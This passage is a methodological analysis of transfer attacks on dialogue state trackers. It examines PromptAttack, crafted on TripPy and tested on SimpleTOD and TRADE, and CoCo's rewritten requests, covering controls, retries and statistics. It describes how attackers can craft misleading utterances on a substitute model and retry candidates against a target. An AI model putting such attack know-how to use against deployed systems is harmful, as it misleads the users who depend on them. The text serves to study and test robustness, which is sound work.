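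The strict transfer rate can mislead because some turns are hard for every tracker. If the user mentions three places in one sentence, say, almost any edit may flip both the source and the target. Counting only the turns where the source flipped favors these hard turns, even if the source had no part in choosing the words. In the example, the target flips on 75% of the turns where the source flipped and on 33% of the others (160 of 480), but hard turns could explain some or all of that difference. To check, one can compute the same rate for unguided edits. If unguided edits that flip the source also flip the target about 75% of the time, guidance has produced more source flips without making each one more likely to transfer.

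The best course is to count all strict transfers, whether or not the two trackers make the same mistake, and to report separately, after the label check, how many share the same wrong value in the same slot. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observed that image classifiers misled by the same example often agree on its wrong class. It attributed this to the networks having all learned something close to the same linear classifier, and its tests supported this explanation for a large part of the shared errors, though not all of them. Agreement between trackers could similarly point to a common cause, but trackers also agree when an edit has changed the user's request. Agreement on "none" is weak evidence too, since that is the most common value in any belief state.

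### More than one attempt per utterance

The formulas so far assume one altered utterance per turn. Some attacks produce several candidates and count a success if any of them misleads the target. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, for instance, allow transfer attacks ten tries per text. If each candidate has probability q of causing a flip, and the candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of K works is:

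1 − (1 − q)^K

With q = 10% and K = 10, the chance that at least one candidate flips the turn is 65% if the candidates are independent. Ten rewordings of one sentence are not independent, so the real figure will lie between 10% and 65%, depending on how alike they are. Extra tries also raise the rate for unguided edits. If one edit flips a turn 4% of the time, at least one of ten independent edits will flip it 34% of the time. Comparing ten guided candidates with one unguided edit would then show 65% against 4%, and most of that gap would come from the extra tries.

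Scoring this way also assumes that the attacker can send ten candidates one after another until one works, and can tell when it does. That is realistic for someone who can restart a booking conversation and see whether the system searched for the wrong restaurant, but less so for someone who gets only one chance. The score also no longer measures transfer without access to the target, because the target's responses determine which candidate counts.

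For a basic transfer test, the tester should send the target tracker one candidate per utterance, chosen using only the source tracker. The tester can also report results for several attempts, as long as they are labeled with the number of attempts. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks on language models, includes this number in the name of its score, ASR@k, and also reports the average number of attempts a successful attack needed.

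### The matched control and the same-design baseline

In the example, the flip rate is 39%. To interpret it, the tester needs to compare it with the flip rates of edits made without the source tracker and edits made using the best available substitute for the target tracker.

Szegedy and colleagues' results show why the first of these is necessary. One of their targets was a linear classifier whose weights were so heavily restricted that it misclassified 21.2% of its training images. Images crafted on a network with two hidden layers gave an error rate of 21.1% in this classifier. This is not evidence of transfer, because it is no higher than the classifier's ordinary error rate; random noise gave 18.3%. In the opposite direction, images crafted on the linear classifier gave an error rate of 48.1% in the two-layer network. Here the attack clearly had an effect, because the network made no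 errors on its unaltered training images and none under the weaker of two levels of noise.

The two numbers are not enough to conclude that transfer is more than twice as strong in one direction, because the images crafted on the linear classifier were changed more. Their average distortion was 0.14, against 0.058 for those crafted on the two-layer network. The weaker noise had a strength of 0.1, which falls between these two distortions. Even the stronger noise, at 0.3, caused only 5% errors in the two-layer network, so it is safe to conclude that the attack worked. However, it is unclear how much of the difference between the directions comes from the size of the changes.

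A matched control therefore has to alter the same utterances, in the same places and to the same extent, without help from the source tracker. For PromptAttack, this means masking the same words, then having BERT fill the gaps using a prompt that contains no information about TripPy. The prompt could be random vectors of the same length and typical size as the tuned ones or, for the discrete version, a false belief state drawn without consulting TripPy's output. The rule for choosing among BERT's suggestions must also stay the same. Dong and colleagues' unguided edits are not a matched control because they use no prompt and pick words differently from the attack, and either difference could affect the number of flips.

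The control edits should match the attack in how much they actually change the utterances. BERT may restore masked words more often when no misleading prompt precedes the sentence. The control would then contain more unaltered utterances, which cannot flip a tracker's prediction, and the attack would look better by comparison. A tester can avoid this by having BERT fill the gap again whenever it restores the original word, in both sets of edits.

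The same-design baseline gives a rough estimate of how well an attacker could do with a substitute if they knew everything about how the target was built but could not obtain its parameters. Researchers train a second tracker with the same design and data as the target but a new random start, craft edits on it, and test them on the target. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, used such a baseline to avoid mistaking a vulnerable target for a well-matched source.

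Suppose the same 560 turns give these results, with every edit having passed the label check:

| Edits | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 95 | 17% |
| Crafted on the source tracker | 220 | 39% |
| Crafted on the target's twin | 280 | 50% |

Of the 220 flips, 95 are about what unguided edits would have caused anyway. Guidance from the source adds 125, and guidance from the twin adds 185. The source tracker thus achieves this share of the attainable gain:

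(220 − 95) / (280 − 95) = 125 / 185 ≈ 68%

The source's share of the gain shows that the source is a fairly good substitute for the target, which the flip rate alone does not show. But the share cannot replace the counts. Suppose another target also gets 560 turns right, and the control flips 260 of them, the source-crafted edits 300 and the twin-crafted edits 320. The flip rate is higher, at 54%, and the source's share of the gain is almost unchanged, at 67%. But guidance adds only 40 flips, because this tracker is so fragile that the control already flips 260 turns.

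The share is too unstable to use when the control's and the twin's results are close. If they flip 260 and 270 turns, a five-turn change in the source's result moves the share by 50 percentage points. The share can also exceed 100%, because edits crafted on a twin do not set a strict upper limit. Yuan and colleagues found that examples crafted on several models together sometimes did better. The twin's result will also be too low if the attack method suits the source's design better than the target's.

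PromptAttack's continuous versions would have this last problem, because vectors tuned on a twin of SimpleTOD would belong to GPT-2's embedding space and mean little to BERT, which has to fill the gaps. The discrete version avoids it because its prompt is plain text, so it is easier to use for a baseline on a different design.

### Errors that last, and turns that cannot fail

Unlike the separate texts in text classification, the turns a tracker processes are linked. A test that alters every user utterance in a dialogue can therefore count one mistake many times, especially if the tracker reuses its earlier output, as TripPy does.

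A carried-over error also hides the effect of later edits. If an altered first utterance makes TripPy miss the area and the user never repeats it, turn four has already failed, so nobody can tell whether the edit in that turn would have made TripPy fail by itself.

A turn can meet the definition of strict transfer even when the two trackers' errors are unrelated. Suppose TripPy's state in turn four is wrong only because of the missing area, and SimpleTOD misreads the hotel name in that turn's altered utterance. Both trackers were right on the original utterance and are wrong on the altered one, so the turn counts as strict transfer.

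The cleanest procedure is to alter one turn at a time:

1. Run the tracker on the original dialogue and save its belief state after every turn.
2. For turn t, restore the original text of all earlier turns and the state saved after turn t − 1.
3. Replace only the user utterance in turn t, run the tracker, and score that turn.
4. Discard the result before moving to turn t + 1.

Li and colleagues build their test conversations similarly, replacing only the latest user utterance and keeping the earlier text. With a tracker such as TripPy, errors will still carry over if the script restores the original text but feeds the state predicted from an altered utterance into the next turn.

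Altering every turn is still a sensible way to test how a system copes with a user who speaks oddly throughout. The results are most naturally measured per dialogue, for instance as the share of dialogues that end with a wrong belief state. To measure how much harm a single edit does, a tester can continue the original dialogue after the altered turn and count the turns until the state is right again. This separates how easily a tracker errs from how long its errors last.

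In some turns, such as "thanks, that's all", the user adds nothing to the belief state. Li and colleagues left these turns unaltered in their test and calculated that TRADE's correct answers on them make up 13.8% of the whole test set, so its joint goal accuracy could not fall below that figure. TRADE therefore lost 30.8 of a possible 35.6 points, or about 87%, on their hardest conversations. If an attack does alter these turns, they may be hard to flip and may lower the average flip rate. Reporting the two kinds of turn separately avoids both problems.

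### Cleaning the outputs

Each tracker comes with its own cleaning rules, so Li and colleagues applied SimpleTOD's script to all three of their trackers. The choice of script also affects claims about improved trackers. Dong and colleagues retrained TripPy with PromptAttack's utterances added to its training data, and the resulting tracker scores 67.3% with Li and colleagues' procedure and 60.56% with TripPy's own cleaning rules.

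Comparisons that use different cleaning scripts may also use different versions of a tracker. The retrained tracker beats CoCo-trained TripPy by 4.7 points under the first procedure, but its published lead with TripPy's own cleaning is only 0.03 points. The lead is smaller mainly because the second comparison uses a version of CoCo-trained TripPy that had eight rounds of generated conversations, while the first used a version with one. Li and colleagues report 56.00% for the one-round version with TripPy's own cleaning, and the retrained tracker's lead over that figure is 4.56 points.

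Cleaning usually includes a value list, which defines which spellings count as the same value. It might accept "guest houses" for "guest house", or "the adc theatre" for "adc theatre". Such lists matter more for trackers that copy text, like TripPy, which returns the text it selects, than for SimpleTOD, which tends to write values in the form it has seen in training labels. If an edit makes TripPy include "the" in a theatre's name, the change counts as a flip under exact comparison but not under a list that accepts both spellings. Accepting both is preferable here because the user would get the right theatre either way.

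A list can also accept too many values. If it treats any value beginning with "cambridge" as Cambridge, it will accept "cambridge street" and miss the kind of boundary error that an altered neighbouring word can cause. The tester should choose one script and one list before looking at any altered utterance, and apply them to every tracker, for both original and altered utterances. Scoring everything again by exact comparison then shows how many flips are only differences in spelling.

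### Testing whether the difference is real

The source-crafted edits and the control edits in the example alter the same 560 turns. This allows a paired comparison, which asks for each turn which of the two edits flipped it. Suppose the results are:

| | Control edit flips the turn | Control edit does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Source-crafted edit flips the turn** | 70 | 150 |
| **Source-crafted edit does not** | 25 | 315 |

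The comparison depends on the 175 turns that flip under only one of the two edits. The 70 that flip under both and the 315 that flip under neither don't show which edit is stronger. If guidance made no difference, each of the 175 would be equally likely to flip under either edit, so about 87 or 88 would flip only under the source-crafted edit, give or take 7. The actual number is 150. McNemar's test formalises this calculation. Testing both edits on the same turns largely removes the effect of turn difficulty, because hard turns are hard under both edits.

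If the label check removes either version of an utterance, the tester should drop the whole turn from the comparison and report how many turns were dropped this way. The flip rates of two targets are comparable only on turns that both got right on the original utterances. SimpleTOD and TRADE get different turns right, and TRADE's are probably easier on average because there are fewer of them.

McNemar's test assumes that the turns are independent, and in dialogues they are not. A user who writes in an unusual style does so in every turn, and an awkward restaurant name may come up three times. Altering one turn at a time stops errors from carrying over, but it does not remove these similarities. Suppose the 560 turns come from 140 dialogues, four from each, and the outcomes within a dialogue have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of:

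1 + (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.6

The 560 turns carry only as much information as 350 independent ones, and a margin of error calculated from 560 would be too narrow.

Resampling whole dialogues takes care of this without any need to estimate the correlation:

1. Draw 140 dialogues at random from the 140, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Keep all the turns of each dialogue drawn, with their results under the control, source-crafted and twin-crafted edits.
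3. Recalculate the flip rates, their differences and the share of the attainable gain.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

All the scores should come from the same draw, because the control score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the share of the attainable gain. Calculating separate margins of error for the two would ignore this. To test significance, the tester can randomly swap the labels "source-crafted" and "control" for whole dialogues at a time and count how often this produces a difference as large as the observed one.

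Strict transfer rates are especially uncertain because they are based on few turns. The rate of 60 out of 80 in the example has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 percentage points, even if all 80 turns are independent.

Resampling dialogues shows how much the result depends on which conversations are in the test set, but not how much it depends on training. Another copy of the target, trained from a new random start, might flip on 190 turns or on 250, and masking different words would change the result again. To support a claim about SimpleTOD as a design, the tester should train several copies of both source and target, craft a new set of edits for each source, and report the spread of the results, because more test dialogues would not make up for having trained only one copy. A claim about one trained tracker doesn't require further copies.

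### What a transfer report must state

- How each target differs from the source in design, pretraining, training dialogues and random start, and how many copies of each the tester trained.
- What access to the source the attack used, how many candidates it made per utterance, and how it chose among them.
- How many turns the tester altered, and how many of each kind of edit failed the label check.
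- For each target, the number of originally correct turns, flips, recoveries and strict transfers, with the number of source flips that the target could have shared. Readers can then calculate any rate they prefer.
- The same counts for the matched control and for edits crafted on the target's twin.
- Whether the tester altered one turn at a time or the whole dialogue, and which earlier belief state the tracker received.
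- The version of the labels, the cleaning script and the value list.
- Confidence intervals from resampling whole dialogues, and the spread across training runs.

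## The TripPy experiment: what its transfer results show

Dong and colleagues measured how often utterances crafted on TripPy misled three other trackers, but did not report whether the same utterances also misled TripPy. The published accuracies and success rates partly answer this by limiting how large the overlap can be. The team also tested edits made without any source tracker, which roughly indicate how many errors to expect from rewording alone.

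### The published results

The team chose TripPy as the source because earlier robustness tests had found that trackers that classify, as TripPy's gates do, are harder to mislead than trackers that generate text. They ran the finished utterances on CoCo-trained TripPy, SimpleTOD and TRADE, using Li and colleagues' code and cleaning script. For comparison, they tested four kinds of edit that involve no source tracker:

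- **BERT-M:** BERT fills gaps in the utterance without a prompt.
- **Paraphrase:** a language model writes a new utterance that performs the same dialogue acts, such as asking for an address.
- **Word noise:** a program replaces words with synonyms and inserts, swaps or deletes words at random.
- **Disfluency:** a program adds the hesitations and corrections of spontaneous speech.

Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the drop in joint goal accuracy, in points.

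| | TripPy (source) | CoCo-trained TripPy | SimpleTOD | TRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original utterances | 61.3% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 49.4% |
| PromptAttack, minimising version | 18.2% (9.3) | 18.4% (9.8) | 40.6% (18.6) | 33.3% (13.6) |
| PromptAttack, maximising version | 16.3% (8.0) | 16.3% (8.5) | 60.0% (31.0) | 34.1% (13.7) |
| PromptAttack, discrete version | 16.0% (7.7) | 16.9% (8.9) | 37.9% (17.1) | 34.0% (13.6) |
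| BERT-M | 5.0% (2.4) | 4.8% (2.5) | 16.4% (6.4) | 11.5% (3.5) |
| Paraphrase | 5.6% (1.0) | 4.7% (1.1) | 19.3% (3.4) | 14.1% (0.6) |
| Word noise | 1.9% (0.8) | 1.6% (0.7) | 9.5% (2.4) | 4.9% (0.6) |
| Disfluency | 9.3% (4.8) | 11.4% (6.5) | 36.6% (17.2) | 39.9% (17.7) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that PromptAttack shows "good transferability", and the case for this is strong. Every version of PromptAttack misled every target tracker at least 2.3 times as often as BERT-M did. The result on TRADE is the most impressive, because TRADE's design has little in common with TripPy's, yet PromptAttack's utterances, crafted on TripPy, misled it about three times as often as BERT-M's. Success rates were also at least as high on every target as on TripPy, whereas an attack fitted to the quirks of one tracker would normally be weaker on others.

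The practical finding therefore holds, at least when measured against the inherited labels. Someone who has never seen SimpleTOD can craft utterances on TripPy and expect them to make SimpleTOD's output differ from the label on many turns it previously got right. In the worst case, SimpleTOD's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 25.0%. It is harder to tell how much of this effect depended on TripPy.

### How much the prompt adds

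BERT-M is the closest thing in the experiment to a matched control. It changes 28.1% of tokens, the same share as PromptAttack at its heaviest setting, and it also uses BERT to fill the gaps and protects values and stopwords. Compared with BERT-M, the minimising version, which was the strongest on TripPy, gives these results by calculation:

| | TripPy | CoCo-trained TripPy | SimpleTOD | TRADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
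| Success rate minus BERT-M's | 13.2 points | 13.6 points | 24.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Success rate divided by BERT-M's | 3.6 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The two rows rank the trackers in nearly opposite orders. The prompt's effect in points is largest on SimpleTOD and smallest on TripPy, which suggests that the attack works even better on other trackers than on its source, TripPy. As a multiple, the effect is largest on the two trackers with TripPy's design and smallest on SimpleTOD, which suggests that part of the attack's strength is specific to that design. An attacker who wants to cause as many errors as possible will care about points, but neither scale is obviously right for deciding whether the prompt exploits something peculiar to TripPy.

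The difficulty is that SimpleTOD and TRADE are more fragile to begin with. One way to allow for this is to suppose that each turn a tracker gets right has a margin of safety, and that an edit flips the turn when it pushes harder than the margin allows. A fragile tracker has thinner margins on average. If the margins follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the extra push that PromptAttack gives, in standard deviations, is:

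extra push = Φ⁻¹(PromptAttack's success rate) − Φ⁻¹(BERT-M's success rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. For the minimising version, the extra push is 0.74 on TripPy, 0.76 on CoCo-trained TripPy, 0.74 on SimpleTOD and 0.77 on TRADE. On this scale, the prompt strengthened the edits by almost the same amount on every tracker, and the trackers' fragility alone accounts for the differences in success rate.

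The normal curve is an assumption, and four trackers are too few to test it. Still, the result shows that the published figures are compatible with two very different explanations. The first is that the prompt exploited weaknesses in TripPy that the other trackers share completely, which is the interesting kind of transfer. The second is that the prompt made BERT choose more disruptive words that would cause errors in any tracker, so tuning it on TripPy hardly mattered. If the second is right, an attacker could leave out the source tracker and put random vectors in front of the utterance.

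Some of the altered utterances make the second account plausible. In one published case, "The restaurant is for six as well" became "The restaurant is for six as t", and TripPy missed the number of people. BERT would be unlikely to put a "t" there without a prompt, so the prompt vectors may simply have disrupted its predictions. Untuned vectors might do the same, but a comparison with BERT-M doesn't test this because BERT-M puts nothing in front of the utterance.

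BERT-M's rule for choosing words probably biases the comparison in the other direction. BERT-M takes the last of BERT's 20 best words, which produces odder sentences than taking the first. A control that took the first would probably cause fewer errors, so the prompt would seem to add more errors. The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

### How many of the errors are strict transfers

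A strict transfer requires the same altered utterance to flip both trackers. The number of strict transfers therefore cannot be higher than the number of flips on either one. Dong and colleagues do not report flips, but one can estimate them by assuming, as before, that the success rate is the share of originally correct turns that the edit made wrong:

flips as a share of all turns = success rate × accuracy on original utterances

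The accuracy figures support this assumption. Flips can never be fewer than the net loss of accuracy, and the estimated flips exceed that loss for all 28 combinations of edit and tracker in the results. If the success rate instead counted every wrong answer to an altered utterance, it would be 75% for SimpleTOD under the maximising version, where accuracy fell to 25.0%, but the published rate is 60.0%.

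For the maximising version, the estimates are:

SimpleTOD: 0.600 × 56.0% = 33.6% of all turns

TripPy: 0.163 × 61.3% = 10.0% of all turns

Even if every utterance that flipped TripPy also flipped SimpleTOD, strict transfers would make up only 10.0 of SimpleTOD's 33.6 points, or about 30%. At least 70% of SimpleTOD's flips occurred on turns where the attack had not flipped TripPy. The same calculation for all three versions gives:

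| Version | Turns that flip TripPy | Turns that flip SimpleTOD | SimpleTOD flips that are not strict transfers | Turns that flip TRADE | TRADE flips that are not strict transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising | 11.2% | 22.7% | at least 51% | 16.5% | at least 32% |
| Maximising | 10.0% | 33.6% | at least 70% | 16.8% | at least 41% |
| Discrete | 9.8% | 21.2% | at least 54% | 16.8% | at least 42% |

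These minimums assume the largest possible overlap, and the real shares must be higher if any of TripPy's flips fell on turns that the target had already got wrong. The published totals are also consistent with there being no strict transfers. The estimates would barely change if the success rates excluded the 4% to 6% of cases in which BERT restored the original words, because all the trackers received the same utterances and their flip counts would shrink by about the same factor.

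The bound is uninformative for CoCo-trained TripPy. The minimising version flipped this model on an estimated 11.5% of turns, compared with 11.2% for TripPy, so nearly all of the CoCo-trained model's flips could be strict transfers.

A defender of the original conclusion could reasonably object that strict transfer is too narrow a criterion. An edit might exploit a weakness that both trackers share, bring TripPy close to an error without causing one, and cause an error in SimpleTOD because its margins are thinner. Strict transfer would exclude this real effect of guidance. However, the results don't distinguish such near misses from errors that SimpleTOD would have made under any odd rewording. TripPy's internal scores could help, because its gate assigns a probability to each class. A tester could check whether the probability of the correct class dropped on the turns where only SimpleTOD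 failed, and whether BERT-M's edits lowered it less.

The bound also matters for an attacker. Sending every altered utterance to SimpleTOD, including the large majority that had no effect on TripPy, makes SimpleTOD fail on 60.0% of the turns it originally got right. An attacker could instead test each utterance on TripPy first and send only the ones that worked. The success rate would then be the strict transfer rate, which Dong and colleagues do not report. Testing on TripPy first would be worthwhile only if that rate were clearly higher than 60%.

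### The 60% on SimpleTOD

The maximising version's result on SimpleTOD is the outlier in the experiment. Its gain over BERT-M was 1.23 on SimpleTOD, compared with 0.66 to 0.79 on the other three trackers. The other two versions misled SimpleTOD about 40% of the time. On TRADE, all three versions were within a point of one another, and on TripPy the maximising version was slightly weaker than the minimising one.

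The additional 19 points are hard to attribute to weaknesses the attack found in TripPy, because whatever caused them did not make the utterances more effective on that tracker. General oddness is not a good explanation either, since the more damaging utterances were very slightly more predictable to GPT-2, the language model from which SimpleTOD starts. Dong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 175.5 for the maximising version's utterances and 177.6 for the minimising version's.

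The words that the maximising version puts in the gaps may interfere with how SimpleTOD writes out its state, or something may have gone wrong in that one run. The paper reports a single result and does not discuss the difference. The 60% is likely to be the experiment's most quoted result, and it most needs repeating. Until someone repeats the run, the 40.6% is a safer figure for how vulnerable SimpleTOD is to utterances crafted on TripPy.

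### Errors that the accuracy figures hide

Recoveries hide much of the harm that paraphrasing does to SimpleTOD, as they do for TRADE. Paraphrasing lowered SimpleTOD's accuracy by only 3.4 points, but its success rate was 19.3%. This works out to about 10.8% of all turns going from right to wrong and about 7.4% going from wrong to right, so recoveries offset more than two-thirds of the newly wrong turns.

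The choice of measure even changes which edit appears more damaging, and therefore which one a tester would choose as the stronger baseline for PromptAttack. BERT-M lowered SimpleTOD's accuracy by 6.4 points, almost twice as much as paraphrasing did, but had a lower success rate, at 16.4%. The same reversal occurs with TripPy and TRADE.

The paper switches baselines between measures when it describes the results on TRADE. It reports that the maximising version lowers accuracy by a further 10.2 points and raises success rate by 20.0 points compared with the baselines that add no new values. The accuracy figure is relative to BERT-M, the strongest of those baselines on accuracy, and the success rate figure is relative to paraphrasing, the strongest on success rate. The comparison is fair, but a reader could easily assume that both figures use the same baseline.

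Recoveries also say something in PromptAttack's favour:

| Edits tested on SimpleTOD | Flips, as a share of all turns | Recoveries, as a share of all turns | Recoveries per 100 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 10.8% | 7.4% | 69 |
| BERT-M | 9.2% | 2.8% | 30 |
| PromptAttack, minimising version | 22.7% | 4.1% | 18 |
| PromptAttack, maximising version | 33.6% | 2.6% | 8 |

These calculations all rest on the same assumption as before. A paraphrase seems to act somewhat like a second attempt at the turn for SimpleTOD, which often succeeds where it had failed. PromptAttack's edits harm its performance much more consistently. This could be because the edits are guided, but it could also be because they are simply more disruptive or more often change what the user is asking for.

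### Disfluency on TRADE

Disfluency damaged TRADE the most, with a success rate of 39.9% and a 17.7-point drop in accuracy. PromptAttack reached at most 34.1% and 13.7 points. On SimpleTOD, disfluency did about as much damage as the discrete version of PromptAttack, lowering accuracy to 38.8% compared with 38.9%. Dong and colleagues write that PromptAttack outperformed all four baselines on SimpleTOD, but the discrete version did so only on success rate.

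The researchers attribute disfluency's strength to the competing values it inserts. They designed their own attack to avoid new values, so they compare it mainly with the other three kinds of edit. But their attack can still introduce new values. In one published case, it changed "in cheap price range" to "in cheap french english", and TripPy recorded French as the type of food. The discrete version might be especially prone to this, since its prompt places a false value just before the gaps that BERT has to fill.

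Although no tracker guided the disfluency edits, they misled TRADE more than four times as often as they misled TripPy, and SimpleTOD almost four times as often. If someone had made the same edits while superficially consulting TripPy, the results would have looked like excellent transfer.

### Comparisons the experiment leaves out

The experiment only tests transfer from TripPy to other trackers, not from SimpleTOD or TRADE to TripPy. The team chose TripPy partly for its robustness, so the attack always runs from a robust tracker to one that is either more fragile or nearly identical. Testing the reverse direction would be informative because the target's fragility could not inflate the result. If utterances crafted on TRADE also misled TripPy about 18% of the time, that would show that the attack does not depend on having TripPy as its source. With the discrete version, this test would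 require little more than replacing TripPy's predictions in the prompt with TRADE's.

The experiment also used only one trained copy of each tracker. Without a second TRADE trained from a new random start, it has no same-design baseline, so the 33.3% may be close to what a well-informed attacker could achieve in practice or far below it.

CoCo-trained TripPy partly fills this gap, though only for TripPy's own design. Each of the seven kinds of edit succeeds at nearly the same rate on both models, and the largest difference, for disfluency, is 2.1 points. The 18.4% on this target is therefore roughly what one would expect from a near-copy of the source, and it is almost no evidence of whether the attack would transfer to a new design. Counting it as one of three successful transfers makes the evidence look broader than it is.

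The team reported transfer only at the heaviest setting. They did test lighter edits, but only on TripPy:

| Perturbation ratio | 7.7% | 10.2% | 15.2% | 22.6% | 28.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tokens replaced | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Success rate, minimising version | 4.9% | 6.2% | 9.7% | 14.4% | 18.2% |
| Success rate, maximising version | 4.6% | 6.3% | 9.5% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

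At the lightest setting, the minimising version replaced about one token and misled TripPy 4.9% of the time. BERT-M replaced 28.1% of tokens to reach 5.0%. This is good evidence that the prompt makes each replacement more effective, at least on the source tracker.

The success rate grows almost as if each replaced token were a separate chance to flip the turn. With a 4.9% chance per token, 4.4 independent tokens would give:

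1 − (1 − 0.049)^4.4 ≈ 20%

This is close to the measured 18.2%. If the targets responded in the same way, replacing one token would flip SimpleTOD about 11% of the time and TRADE about 9%. These are only projections, since one word in a short request may matter much more to some trackers than to others. But they suggest that transfer rates would be much lower for edits light enough to preserve the meaning well. The human judges' ratings were clearly better at the lightest setting, which makes it more relevant to a valid attack, but no transfer figures exist for it.

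Prompt length offers a small clue about how much the tuning matters. Dong and colleagues tried the maximising version with 5, 10 and 15 vectors. At the heaviest setting, the success rate on TripPy fell slightly as the prompt grew, from 16.3% to 15.9% and then 15.1%. The longest prompt has three times as many adjustable numbers as the shortest, so it could in principle fit TripPy's weaknesses more closely. It may have needed more training, since the team gave all three the same training and notes that shorter prompts are faster to optimise. The same pattern would also appear if most of the effect came from putting any unfamiliar vectors in front of the utterance. Testing five random vectors would take little compute and would distinguish between the two explanations.

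### Retraining TripPy on the attack

The version of TripPy that Dong and colleagues retrained with PromptAttack's utterances is six points more accurate on the original test utterances, but it is no harder to attack:

| | TripPy | Retrained TripPy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original utterances | 61.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy under the minimising version | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| Success rate, minimising version | 18.2% | 18.5% |
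| Success rate, maximising version | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| Success rate, BERT-M | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Success rate, disfluency | 9.3% | 10.1% |

The retrained tracker is still the better one to deploy, because it gets more turns right with or without an attack. However, its higher accuracy under attack comes entirely from its higher accuracy without one. By calculation, the minimising version flips about 12.5% of all turns after retraining, compared with 11.2% before.

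This is surprising if the attack works by using kinds of wording absent from TripPy's training data, because the retrained tracker's data included many examples from the same attack. One possible explanation is that the team tuned new prompts on the retrained tracker and found new weaknesses. The paper does not make clear whether they did this or reused the earlier utterances. If they reused them, the 18.5% is a transfer result, from TripPy to a tracker of the same design that had been trained to resist the attack.

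Wrong labels could also keep the success rate unchanged, because a tracker that correctly interprets a changed request is still marked wrong, however good its training. TripPy, CoCo-trained TripPy and retrained TripPy learned from different data, yet the minimising version's success rates on them are 18.2%, 18.4% and 18.5%, and the maximising version's is 16.3% on all three. A fixed set of utterances with outdated labels would produce such stable rates, but so would a weakness in TripPy's design. Relabelling the utterances that flip all three trackers would show how much each explanation contributes.

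If outdated labels do make up a large part of the successes, the altered training utterances would contain the same kind of mistake, and retraining would sometimes teach the tracker to ignore what the user said. The accuracy figures wouldn't reveal this. The six-point gain on ordinary utterances suggests that the extra data helped more than it hurt on the original test set, but that test set comes from the same source as the training data and is labelled in some of the same ways.

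The retraining results contain one further problem. For the original TripPy, they repeat the figures from the main results for six of the seven kinds of edit. The exception is the discrete version:

| Discrete version on the original TripPy | Main results | Retraining results |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 53.6% | 55.8% |
| Success rate | 16.0% | 11.3% |

The paper does not explain the difference between the 16.0% and 11.3% figures, which affects several conclusions. The discrete version misled the retrained tracker 12.6% of the time, so retraining helped against it if the earlier rate was 16.0%, but made the tracker slightly more vulnerable if it was 11.3%. Using 11.3% also raises the minimum share of SimpleTOD's flips that are not strict transfers from 54% to 67%, and TRADE's from 42% to 59%.

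A lighter setting could explain the lower figures, since they fall between the minimising version's results at perturbation ratios of 15.2% and 22.6%. Or the team may have run the attack twice and got different results, because the discrete version draws its false values at random. In that case, the 4.7-point gap is the only published indication of how much the success rate varies between runs, and it is more than twice the difference between the strongest and weakest versions of PromptAttack on TripPy in the main results.

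## Failures that trackers share without a source model

In the TripPy experiment, disfluency edits made without guidance from any tracker hurt TRADE's performance more than any version of PromptAttack did. Several research teams have built whole test sets without a source tracker, and these can cause shared failures in trackers of very different designs. The teams' results show how large these failures can be and what causes them.

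### How CoCo writes a new request

Li and colleagues designed CoCo because the MultiWOZ test set contains little that is missing from the training set. For slots that hold names and places, between 95.6% and 99.5% of the test values also occur in the training data. The two sets also combine slots in similar ways. When a user gives the number of people for a restaurant booking, the other slots in the same utterance are mostly the day and the time. The type of food makes up only 1.6% of these other slots in the test set and 2.1% in the training set. As a result, trackers are hardly ever tested on an ordinary request such as a Chinese restaurant for eight people.

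CoCo replaces one user turn at a time. Take the user who wanted a restaurant in the centre and then asked for British food and a table at 18:00. In their slides, Li and colleagues use this turn to show the procedure:

1. CoCo changes the turn's goal, meaning the slots and values that this turn contributes. It can drop a slot, change a value or add a slot. Here it drops the time, changes British to Chinese and adds a booking for two people.
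2. A language model writes several candidate utterances for the new goal. The model is a small version of T5, trained on MultiWOZ to produce the user's words from a goal and the system's previous utterance.
3. Two filters remove bad candidates. "I want to book a table at a Chinese restaurant" fails the first because the number of people is missing. "Sure. I want to book a Chinese restaurant for 2 people at 18:00" fails the second because it mentions a time. "Yes, I want to book a table for 2 at a Chinese restaurant" passes both.
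4. A rule updates the label. It keeps "centre" from the earlier turn and adds the new goal, which gives restaurant-area = centre, restaurant-food = Chinese and restaurant-book people = 2.

The correct answer changes with the wording, unlike in PromptAttack, so a tracker that still returns "British" is wrong. A flip here means that the tracker matched the original label on the original request but failed to match the new label on the new request.

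The second filter is a BERT classifier that predicts the slots a turn mentions, which is part of a tracker's task. Since TripPy also starts from BERT, the filter might remove utterances that are especially hard for TripPy. This doesn't seem to matter much, because removing the filter lowers accuracy by a further 0.9 points for TRADE, 1.1 for SimpleTOD and 1.0 for TripPy.

If no candidate passes both filters, a variant called CoCo+ replaces only the values in the original utterance. It keeps any value that the system mentioned first, because changing a recommended restaurant in the user's reply, for example, would make the conversation incoherent.

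Three judges rated 100 turns of each kind, and the majority decided:

| | Utterance expresses exactly its goal | Sounds human |
|---|---|---|
| Original utterances | 85% | 87% |
| CoCo, original goal | 91% | 90% |
| CoCo, frequent slot combinations | 99% | 90% |
| CoCo, any sensible combination | 98% | 79% |
| CoCo, rare combinations | 96% | 82% |

The changed requests match their labels better than the originals do, partly because of MultiWOZ's annotation errors. On this measure, wrong labels can't explain large drops in accuracy. However, the judges did not rate the utterances in which CoCo+ only replaced values, and any slot that the annotators missed is still missing from the labels of those utterances.

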